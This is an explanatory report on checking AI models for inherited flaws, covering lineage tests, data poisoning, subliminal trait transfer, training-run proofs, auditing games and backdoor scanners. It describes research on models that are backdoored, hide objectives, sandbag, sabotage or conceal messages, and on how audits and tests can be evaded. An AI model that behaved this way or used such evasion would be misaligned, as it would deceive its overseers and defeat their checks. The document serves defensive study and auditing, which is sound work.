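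*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, by Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), describes a method that needs no training data. The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect model, a possible parent and a set of unrelated "control" models, then measures how often the suspect produces the same next token as each of the others. If the suspect matches the possible parent significantly more often than it matches any control, the tester concludes that the two are related. The significance threshold is corrected for the number of controls to keep the overall chance of a statistical false alarm at 5%.

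That 5% has a narrower meaning than in the independence tests, because the null hypothesis here is that the suspect resembles the possible parent no more than it resembles a control. Two medical models trained separately on similar data could agree unusually often and trigger a false alarm. Nikolić and colleagues found that sending more prompts caught more derivatives but also produced more of these false alarms. The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the test's positive results on a varied collection of small models were correct.

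Deployment can also weaken the signal if models receive prompts in different formats, such as when a base model takes plain text and its derivative expects a chat. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tested the Nikolić method under these conditions and measured AUC, the probability that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. With mixed formats, the AUC was 0.461 for base models without chat training. When every model received plain text, the AUC across all the models was 0.988.

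Zhang and colleagues' own method looks for shared mistakes:

1. Ask the source model 3,000 multiple-choice questions from a public exam set, with the answer options in several orders.
2. Keep the questions on which it consistently and confidently picks the same wrong answer, and an unrelated model seldom does.
3. Put the best 40 to the suspect model, again varying the order of the options.
4. Calculate how often the suspect gives the source model's answer.

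To set a threshold, a tester can score pairs of models known to be unrelated and choose a score that only 1% of them exceed. At that threshold, Stemma detected 87.8% of related pairs, compared with 19.4% for the Nikolić method under the same mixed prompt formats. But the comparison included only 672 unrelated pairs, so the 1% threshold depends on about seven of them. Checking a suspect model took 38 seconds once the questions were ready.

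### How many of the alarms are right?

To judge how far to trust a positive result, an integrator needs to know both the test's accuracy and what share of the models tested are derivatives. Suppose an integrator checks 1,000 supplier models, 50 of which are undisclosed derivatives of a base model with a known flaw. The test catches 95% of derivatives and wrongly flags 2% of the other models.

| | Derivatives | Other models | Total |
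|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | about 47 | 19 | about 66 |
| Not flagged | about 3 | 931 | about 934 |

About 71% of the flags are right, so an integrator that accused every flagged supplier would be wrong more than a quarter of the time. If only five of the 1,000 models were derivatives, the same test would produce about five correct flags and 20 false ones.

Nikolić and colleagues report that 90% to 95% of their test's positive results were correct, but 383 of the 531 models in their larger benchmark were derivatives. That share of correct positives would be lower in a collection with few derivatives. In the example above, if Cisco's kit had a false alarm rate of 5%, only about half its flags would be correct.

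The integrator can improve these odds by checking the flagged models again with different evidence. If a supplier whose model failed a query test agrees to share the weights, comparing them should eliminate most false alarms. Repeating a similar query test would help less, because the resemblance that caused a false alarm the first time could cause another.

How much evidence a lineage test should require depends on its purpose. Cisco's definition treats models as unrelated when the evidence is ambiguous, because a false accusation can harm a supplier immediately. That makes sense for a licensing dispute, but an integrator looking for products that might contain a dangerous backdoor has more reason to accept false alarms and investigate them.

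### What the tests miss

Distillation is the largest gap in these tests. A student model that starts from random weights contains no weights copied from the teacher, and its answers may resemble the teacher's only on the subjects it learned from the teacher. Heavy compression also makes lineage harder to test, as the errors in Cisco's own test show. With closed models, the supplier controls what a tester can see and could train the model to answer known test questions differently. Neither Stemma nor the Nikolić method is claimed to withstand such training, although keeping the questions private would make it harder.

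Comparing both weights and behaviour may give some hint of influence through training data. In *Models don't have passports* (2026), Chang, Shah and colleagues, from Cisco and the AI company VAIL, studied Nvidia's Nemotron models. According to Nvidia's documentation, some of these started from Alibaba's Qwen weights, some from Llama's and some from Nvidia's own. For each Nemotron model, they found the most similar models in a catalogue and counted how many were Qwen models. Cisco's kit compared weights, while VAIL's method compared the probabilities models gave to possible next tokens.

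| Starting weights | Qwen share of similar models, by weights | Qwen share of similar models, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Nvidia | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods ranked the three groups as the documentation would suggest. The Nvidia group resembled Qwen more than expected in behaviour but not in weights. Nvidia has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could explain the difference. But the two companies also used different catalogues and methods, and Chang and colleagues could not rule out those explanations. The results are also averages over groups with known origins, so they do not show how reliably either method would detect a single undisclosed derivative.

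Even a correct match does not show that a model inherited a flaw, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. Later training may have removed the flaw, as it removed some of the planted behaviours in the fine-tuning experiments described earlier. An integrator that finds a match with a flawed base model still has to test the derivative for that flaw. A model without a match may also have the same flaw, since developers who start from different weights can still train on the same insecure code.

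## Checking training data and training runs

A finished model's weights and answers reveal little about its training data, so developers have to check the data before training starts. They also need to save evidence during the run, because an outside auditor cannot recreate it later.

### Tracing data to its source

A developer traces each dataset to its source while compiling the lineage record described earlier. Some information has to be logged during training or it is lost. Grác and Ukrop, in *Unpacking AI’s black box*, an article from the software company Red Hat, note that this is often true of details such as the hardware and library versions. If the model is fine-tuned later, a different company may have the details.

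*Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observed that developers could already make verifiable statements about their data, but usually made general claims in model cards instead, especially about fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Fine-tuning datasets should be the easiest to document properly because they are much smaller than the web-scale text used in pretraining, the first stage of training.

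### How many poisoned documents are enough?

Data poisoning means planting examples in a training set to give the model a behaviour its developer doesn't want. Researchers once assumed an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Larger models received more text, up to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, and these documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

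The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. When the researchers fine-tuned existing models, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

Getting 250 poisoned documents into a web-scale dataset looks feasible. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training dataset.

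But 250 is not a universal threshold. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. In a related experiment, more pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Later studies have found quite different numbers:

- *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant a hidden tool call in a 4-billion-weight Qwen model. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common at about 1,000. The count mattered and the percentage did not, as in the earlier study.
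- In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the 4,500 examples that taught a model to refuse harmful requests was enough for a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. That is only 90 examples.
- Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found that the poisoned share of the data mattered more than the count for the kind of poisoning they studied.

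Evidence on post-training is also mixed. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned models' pretraining data, then used only clean data to train the models to run commands on a computer. With 0.1% of pretraining tokens poisoned and the more effective of two triggers in the prompt, the 4-billion-weight model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-weight model. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary capability tests.

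That 0.1% corresponds to roughly 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used the less effective trigger and only 2,500 documents, the success rate was 1.4% in a single training run. By contrast, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* reports that a later round of clean preference training, in which the model learns which of two answers people prefer, deactivated its backdoor. One possible reason is that the preference data covered harmful requests, which were the subject of that backdoor, whereas nothing in Hu and colleagues' clean data contradicted their backdoor. A developer can't rely on later training to remove a flaw that nobody has identified.

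### What a sample of documents can miss

Suppose an auditor reads n documents chosen at random from a collection of N, of which m are poisoned. The chance of seeing at least one poisoned document is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − m/N)ⁿ

If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned and the auditor reads 10,000, the chance of reading at least one poisoned document is about 2.5%. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 1.2 million. At a minute each, that would take one person 20,000 hours, or more than ten years of full-time work. The auditor would also have to recognise the poisoned document, which may read like ordinary text.

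Automated filters can check every document, but they have to catch nearly all the poisoned ones. A filter that catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones would remove 225 of 250 poisoned documents. That would leave 25, well below the 100 that failed in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, but an attacker who planted 2,500 would still have 250 left. False alarms matter less here than when testing a supplier's claims, because the developer could discard all of the roughly 100,000 clean documents wrongly flagged and lose only a thousandth of the data.

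Reading samples still helps to find common problems, such as mislabelling in 1% of a dataset's documents, but it is almost useless for finding a few hundred planted documents.

### Testing datasets separately

Another way to screen a dataset is to train a small model on it and see what the model learns. This test can miss a flaw that appears only when the developer later mixes the dataset with others. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 number sequences, all in response to prompts containing the name Michael. The sequences contained no German, and a student model trained on them alone never answered in German.

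The researchers then added 100,000 clean sequences, written without the German instruction in response to prompts that did not mention Michael. The student now answered in German when asked ordinary questions that mentioned Michael 72% of the time, and never did so when the questions did not mention him. Training for longer on the poisoned sequences alone did not produce this effect.

The likely reason is that number sequences and the name always appeared together in the poisoned data, so training linked the German to the number task in general. The clean sequences showed that the task alone did not call for German, which left the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model, where L is the fraction of the teacher's trait that the student shows when the trigger is present:

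L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is to link the trait to the task and to the trigger during training. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, L is about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and about 76% when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added.

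The effect also occurred with a harmful trait. Clarke and colleagues trained a student model on examples of cheating at tasks, each with a system prompt that asked for cheating. Under that prompt, the model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.3% before training to 6.7% after. The rate was 15.7% when cheating examples made up only 20% of the data and the rest were honest answers to similar tasks under a normal prompt. The rate under the normal prompt hardly changed.

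These experiments mostly used two small models and purpose-built data, so they don't show how often this happens in practice, but they give developers a reason to test the final mixture as well as each dataset. The test prompts should include features peculiar to each source, such as its template or the name of the model that wrote it. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing, although they have not tested this as a defence. When they removed the names from every example in nine versions of the German experiment, the effect disappeared in all nine, but a developer would not know in advance which feature to remove.

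### Hidden traits in synthetic data

Synthetic data (text written by a model) can carry hidden traits, as the owl experiment showed. The most effective simple precaution is to choose a teacher whose base model differs from the student's. Liu and colleagues tested every pairing of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, training each student on the sequences that their preference-gap score predicted would pass on the trait most strongly. Transfer was still much lower when the teacher and student were different models.

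This precaution depends on knowing the teacher's real base model, so a developer may first need to run the lineage tests described in the previous section. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass even between models built on different base models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects, as they do in most commercial training data.

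Developers could instead dilute one teacher's data with another's. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment by Schrodi and colleagues in which taking 25% of the data from an unbiased teacher almost eliminated transfer. But in the German experiment, adding clean data had the opposite effect, because the poisoned prompts contained a distinguishing feature. Dilution is therefore risky when each teacher covers a different subject, since the subject could become the trigger.

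Content filters remove text that mentions a suspected trait or that a model classifies as expressing it, but they can't remove a signal that neither people nor models can detect. Blank and colleagues had a teacher model that preferred tigers paraphrase a public set of instructions and answers without changing the meaning. They applied stricter filters than they had used for numbers, but a Llama student still acquired the preference. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes a harder test, in which teachers told to love dolphins or eagles faithfully paraphrased sentences that disparaged those animals. Clarke and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that content filtering alone is unreliable.

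In both of those experiments, the biased teacher did the paraphrasing. A developer trying to prevent the bias from spreading would have a different model rewrite the teacher's text, hoping to remove the signal but keep the meaning. That may help in some cases, but Draganov and colleagues found a hidden preference that spread between model families and survived all 11 data-level defences they tested, including rewriting by another model.

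The remaining option is to intervene during training. In September 2026 Liu and colleagues proposed a method that measures how far the student is moving towards a particular trait and penalises it for going too far:

1. Before training, choose the trait and write a set of test prompts with fixed answers. The probabilities that the student gives to those answers combine into a single number, d, which measures its drift towards or away from the trait.
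2. Set an upper limit h and a lower limit l, based on how much d normally varies.
3. During training, minimise the usual error plus a penalty:

   total = usual error + λ × [max(0, d − h)² + max(0, l − d)²]

The penalty is zero while d stays between the limits, so training proceeds normally. The penalty grows quickly outside the limits, and λ sets its strength. The table gives the share of answers that showed the trait in Liu and colleagues' experiments, with and without each defence.

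| Defence | Student | Trait | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different base model | Qwen | Owls | 10.4% | 1.0–2.1% |
| Different base model | Gemma | Owls | 29.3% | 1.5–2.1% |
| Different base model | Qwen | Malicious answers | 45.2% | 0.0–0.4% |
| Control during training | Qwen | Owls | 30.7% | 1.7% |
| Control during training | Qwen | Whales | 48.1% | 0.3% |
| Control during training | Qwen | Malicious answers | 29.5% | 6.4% |
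| Control during training | Llama | Owls | 17.8% | 0.6% |

The training-time control hardly reduced Qwen's accuracy on the number task, but it reduced Llama's by about four percentage points in the animal experiments. A more general method, which penalises any large change in the student's answers, lowered Qwen's accuracy by about 12 points when it reduced malicious answers to the same extent. Results without the control varied a lot between runs, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

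Its main weakness is that somebody has to name the trait in advance. A developer could use it against a few serious concerns, such as malicious answers, but it would probably miss a flaw nobody had thought of. Liu and colleagues also leave open whether a trait could return by another path during longer training.

### Proving which data a run used

Screening a dataset achieves little if the developer then trains on different data. Under proof-of-learning schemes, first proposed in 2021, developers keep evidence from the training run. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes this evidence as a series of encrypted checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. Each checkpoint comes with a list of the data used to reach it and technical details such as the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights.

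Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed this into a way to check a developer's claims about its data:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every item in the dataset and uses the hashes to calculate a random seed. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing even one item would produce a completely different order, so it is hard to invent another dataset that fits the same run.
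2. During training, the developer saves regular checkpoints. The stretch of training between two checkpoints is a segment.
3. Afterwards, the developer gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
4. The verifier tests every segment cheaply. Models remember text best just after training on it, so each checkpoint should show a jump in memory for the data in the segment before it. An unusually large change in the weights is also suspicious.
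5. The verifier re-runs any suspicious segments and some random ones, then compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. Hardware introduces small random differences, so the comparison needs some tolerance.

The low-compute tests used 1% of the data in each segment and would require about 1.3% of the original training compute. In experiments on GPT-2, a small older model, they detected runs spliced together from two others, invented checkpoints, and false claims that omitted data had been used in training.

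Undeclared extra data is harder to find because the verifier can't test the model's memory of text it doesn't know about. Re-running the right segment does reveal the addition, even when it amounts to 5% of that segment. If a fraction f of the segments contains undeclared data and the verifier re-runs k random segments, the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

| Share of segments altered | Chance of detection with 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
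|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | about 30,000 |

The formula assumes that the run has many more segments than the verifier checks, and that re-running an altered segment always reveals the change. If one segment in a run of 10,000 is altered, the verifier would have to re-run 9,500 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. Random checks are therefore good at deterring widespread cheating, but they are unlikely to find a single altered segment unless the verifier repeats most of the run.

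The number of saved checkpoints also limits how finely a training run can be checked. Choi and colleagues saved one every 1,000 steps in an 18,000-step run, which gives 18 segments. Saving 10,000 checkpoints of a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, would take 1.4 petabytes, not counting the optimizer's state. To reduce storage, Choi and colleagues suggest that the verifier pick a segment, ask the developer to repeat it with more frequent checkpoints, and then check a smaller piece.

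The method has two larger gaps. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect small additions of data, including those that plant backdoors. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training data during the run. This second gap matters more now than in 2023, because developers commonly use reinforcement learning in post-training. Attestation systems such as AICert, described earlier, could remove the need to repeat the run.

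With either approach, an honest developer passes every check even if the declared dataset contains the 250 poisoned documents.

### Comparing the costs

The compute figures for proofs in this table come from the studies and examples above. The other entries are rough judgements.

| Measure | Compute | Confidentiality | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing sources | Almost none | May reveal suppliers and purchased data | High if done afterwards, lower if logged automatically |
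| Reading a random sample | Almost none | Readers see the sampled data | More than ten person-years in the 95% example |
| Automated filtering | One pass over all the data | Low if done in-house | Low if the developer discards everything flagged |
| Teacher with a different base model | Little extra | Low | Low, unless its real base model is in doubt |
| Control during training | Repeated tests during the run | Low if done in-house | Specialists to choose traits and set limits |
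| Cheap tests of a training proof | About 1.3% of the original run | Verifier needs the data, code and weights | Specialist verifiers |
| Re-running 300 of 10,000 segments | About 3% of the original run | Verifier needs the data, code and weights | Specialist verifiers with suitable hardware |

For proofs of training, confidentiality may be a bigger obstacle than compute. A developer would have to show an outsider its most valuable files, and the verifier would need hardware that can repeat parts of the run. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. The developer would normally disclose only hashes of its data and weights, and supply the files themselves inside the cluster when the verifier needs them. An integrator is unlikely to negotiate such an arrangement alone, but one auditor could check a widely used base model for many customers.

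## Examining a finished model for hidden behaviour

Auditors can also examine the finished model for flaws. This is harder than testing for a known fault, because they don't know what behaviour to look for or which prompts would trigger it.

### What each kind of access allows

| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Chat | Hold conversations with the model and set its system prompt |
| Raw text input | Write the start of the model's answer, or have it continue text outside a conversation |
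| The model's weights | Inspect or alter its internal activity, scan for backdoor triggers, train it further |
| The base model's weights as well | Compare the two models |
| Training data | Search for examples that could have taught a behaviour |

The first two rows cover black-box access, and the next two cover white-box access. Training data is listed separately because a developer can publish a model's weights while keeping its training data private.

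In an automated interview, another model asks the questions. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. The agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, although a person had to review its many transcripts. If a model accepts raw text input, an auditor can also have it write the user's next message or continue a document. A model trained to deny a behaviour when answering as an assistant may still reveal it this way.

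An auditor who notices an odd answer can look for its source in the training data. Semantic search helps because it finds documents by meaning, so the auditor doesn't need to guess their exact wording.

Auditors often inspect a model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity down into features, many of which match recognisable concepts. This works well when the auditor already knows the trigger. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers planted triggers that made models switch from English to French or German. The features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not always control the switch. Qin, Hua and colleagues instead started with a known behaviour and searched for its unknown trigger. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year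 is 2028. Their tools recovered the triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

An auditor who also has the base model can run both models on the same text and see where their internal activity differs most, which should show what later training changed. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that also compares models. When the researchers applied it to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompts on politically sensitive topics in China stood out more than any other group. The paper attributes this to censorship that Alibaba added after pretraining, rather than to anything planted for the experiment.

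### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a flaw and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. In a game run in March 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking (getting high scores from the system that grades it without doing what the scores are meant to measure) and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found this objective.

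People can't replay a game once they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh each time. Anthropic gave the same challenge to an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. The agent succeeded in only 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The data search and inspection tools were key to winning. Anthropic used this game while developing the agent, so the success rates may be higher than they would be on an unfamiliar model.

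Auditors did much worse in a game run by the UK AI Security Institute with FAR.AI and Anthropic, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Two of the five models had been trained to sandbag, or perform below their real ability on tests. The other three were harmless but had odd habits. A team of three or four auditors spent 160 person-hours on the models and classified only one correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and accused all three harmless ones of sandbagging. In a second phase, with 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

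Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so better scores did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, even if they can't tell whether it was there.

Anthropic's auditors had an easier task in January 2026 because the models they examined had not been trained to hide their sabotage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work and added two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. Using its results, a human auditor classified all five models correctly within the two hours allowed.

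The agent's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when summarising thousands of conversations. The human auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. An integrator that buys an automated audit should therefore ask for those transcripts as well as the summary.

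After the game, the researchers got one saboteur model to state its plan by having it write as someone other than the assistant. They had removed the sabotage instructions from its training examples, and they suggest it may have picked up the goal through subliminal learning.

### AuditBench

Each of these games used only a few models. AuditBench has 56, so Sheshadri and colleagues could compare auditing tools more systematically. They trained each version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. In one behaviour, which could directly affect derivative models, the model hides messages in its output when the context suggests it is writing training data.

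The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit to the behaviour. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each attempt with ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tools available to the agent | Access | Success rate |
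|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and continuing documents, with generated inputs | Raw text input | 58.0% |
| Chat and writing user messages, with generated inputs | Raw text input | 53.2% |
| Chat and starting the model's answers, with generated inputs | Raw text input | 51.6% |
| Chat and any one of those three techniques, without generated inputs | Raw text input | 34.5–35.0% |
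| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated interviewer | Chat | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering the model towards honesty | Weights | 22.3% |

"Generated inputs" means that another model wrote a varied set of inputs, ran them all and gave the agent the results. Without this help, the agent often used the techniques badly or not at all. In two-thirds of the attempts where it could have tried continuing a document, it never did.

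White-box tools helped less than the Marks game might suggest. On the models that were easiest to audit, the average success rate was 46.9% with these tools and 40.2% with chat alone. On models trained with the stronger method of concealment, they made the results slightly worse on average. They did help with some behaviours. In one model biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. But a black-box tool with generated inputs did at least as well, succeeding in 15.

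Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, because a tool can produce relevant evidence without helping the agent reach the right answer. Agents that read Petri's transcripts spent less time asking their own questions and missed behaviours they would normally have found through chat alone. In another case, the planted behaviour was writing code that passed specific tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the behaviour. A more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the same evidence.

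How the researchers trained a model mattered as much as the choice of tool. Success averaged 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviours from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned theirs from conversations and had been trained more strongly not to admit them. In the hardest group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Some planted behaviours may also be weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, with Qwen3-14B as the control. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the control did. Only seven passed. The paper's own auditing method, which fine-tunes the suspect model, worked on all seven, but that result excludes the models with the faintest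 behaviours.

### Scanning for backdoor triggers

General audits may never include the trigger for a backdoor in any of their prompts. A scanner looks for the trigger itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe one that Microsoft developed. It needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it chooses its words. Backdoored models tend to reproduce the examples that taught them the backdoor, including the trigger.
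2. Find strings of text that recur in the outputs.
3. Put each string before some ordinary prompts and give it a score:

   L(x) = average over prompts p of [γ A(x, p) + δ H(x, p) + ζ D(x, p)]

A measures how much the model uses string x when it processes the rest of the prompt. H measures how varied the model's possible next tokens are. D is based on the log-probability of the answer the model would have given without x. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each signal. A trigger tends to lower all three signals, so the strings with the lowest scores are the most suspicious. The method then tests the ten most suspicious strings and flags the model if one of them makes its answers to unrelated questions nearly alike, or at least doubles the share of its code that contains vulnerabilities.

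Part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner does not need to recover all of it. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed response, and five of six with a backdoor that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 20%. All 41 fixed-response models had the same trigger and response, so the 88% detection rate applies to only one backdoor. The researchers gave the scanner different weights and a different final test for insecure code, so an auditor who doesn't know which type of backdoor to expect would have to run both versions.

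Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that its scanner can't examine models available only through an online service. The scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response and may miss triggers that developers planted to identify their own models. The study did not cover models that handle images or audio as well as text, or triggers that vary with the context.

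Two later papers suggest further limits. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a released scanner, apparently Microsoft's because it used the same 510 settings, on 18 models whose planted behaviour appeared whenever they performed a particular task. The scanner found no trigger phrases, because these models had none, and its median score was 0.14 for them and 0.17 for clean models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested whether backdoored models reproduce their training examples. Of 512 texts sampled from a model with a planted obsession with Harry Potter, only one was related to the backdoor. However, this test used a single sampling setting and did not run the full scanner.

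Another scanner reads a suspect model's weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that the scanner identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, each with fewer than 400 million weights. The paper also shows that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it. A larger benchmark, *ToxScreen* (2026), includes roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, which should help show whether scanners work on larger models and other kinds of backdoor.

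### What a clean result supports

Suppose that 5% of the models an integrator considers have a serious hidden flaw, and that an audit finds 60% of such flaws. Of 1,000 models, 50 are flawed. The audit catches 30 and misses 20. If it raises no false alarms, 970 models pass, and 20 of those are flawed, which is about 2%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(flaw | clean) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

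Here p is the chance of a flaw before the audit, s is the share of flaws the audit finds, and a is its false-alarm rate. The next table gives the chance that a model that passes the audit is still flawed, assuming no false alarms.

| Share of flaws the audit finds | Chance of a flaw was 5% | Chance of a flaw was 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 3.9% | 16.3% |
| 60% | 2.1% | 9.1% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 2.4% |

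In the 60% example, the audit reduces the risk by more than half, but an integrator with a hundred models that passed should still expect about two to be flawed. A false-alarm rate of 10% would raise the share of flawed models among those that passed only to 2.3%, although the integrator would also reject or investigate many harmless models.

Nobody knows the value of p for commercial models, and s is uncertain too. The 60% is close to the best AuditBench result, but the agent there had ten guesses and knew that the model had a planted behaviour. All 56 models had one, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would flag a clean model. A real auditor with ten guesses would have to check each one, and all ten might be wrong.

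Running the same audit again would help less than the formula suggests. If a second audit were independent of the first and also found 60% of flaws, passing both would reduce the 2.1% to 0.8%. But audits that use the same tools tend to miss the same flaws. With chat alone, the AuditBench agent found excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but found deference to mistaken users in only 17. With Petri's transcripts, it found the deference in 41 attempts and the concern for animal welfare in 37. A second audit is therefore more useful if it uses a different method.

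### Planted flaws and natural ones

Every hit rate above is for flaws that researchers planted, because they need to know the right answer to score an audit. Those flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues planted theirs with narrow fine-tuning, which they note changes a small, interpretable part of a model's internal activity. A flaw acquired gradually from ordinary training data could be more spread out. The auditors in these games also knew what kind of problem to expect, or at least that there might be one.

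Natural flaws could also be easier to find in some cases. Taylor and colleagues note that their models may be harder to detect than ones that learned to sandbag by accident, because theirs were trained to mislead auditors. A model that picks up a habit of writing insecure code by accident has not been trained to hide it, so a scan of its output may be enough to reveal it.

Anthropic says its interviewing agent also found behaviours that nobody had planted, which the company later described in the documentation for Claude 4. They included a tendency for conversations to drift towards spiritual themes. This shows that audits can reveal such behaviours, but it can't give a hit rate, because nobody knows how many others the audit missed. For an integrator, hit rates from planted flaws are rough guides, especially for flaws unlike those in the benchmark.

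### Sharing access and reusing audits

White-box access allows more kinds of test, but anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying its developer. Access to training data could also expose trade secrets. A compromise may be possible, because the three best tools in AuditBench needed only raw text input. A supplier could offer auditors this kind of input through an online service and keep the weights private. It would probably not offer it to every customer, because raw text input lets users write the start of the model's answer, which can make its safeguards easier to bypass.

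For tests that need the weights, the auditor could work on the developer's premises or on an isolated cluster like the one proposed for checking training runs. Developers could also run the scanner themselves, but customers would have to trust the developers' results. Open-weight models mostly avoid this problem because outsiders can get the weights. Microsoft's scanner needs no extra training, so a site that hosts such models could run it on them.

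One thorough audit of a popular base model could save hundreds of integrators from repeating the work, but its findings may not hold after further training, which can weaken or erase a flaw, as described earlier, or add one to a clean model. The AuditBench models learned their behaviours from as few as 6,000 conversations, half of them ordinary.

The audit of a base model is a starting point for auditing its derivatives. Whoever fine-tunes the model can repeat the automated tests on the new version and compare its internal activity with the base model's to focus on what has changed. An audit report should give the system prompts the auditor used and the hash of the weights file, so that an integrator can check whether the audit covered the exact model it plans to deploy or only the one it was derived from.

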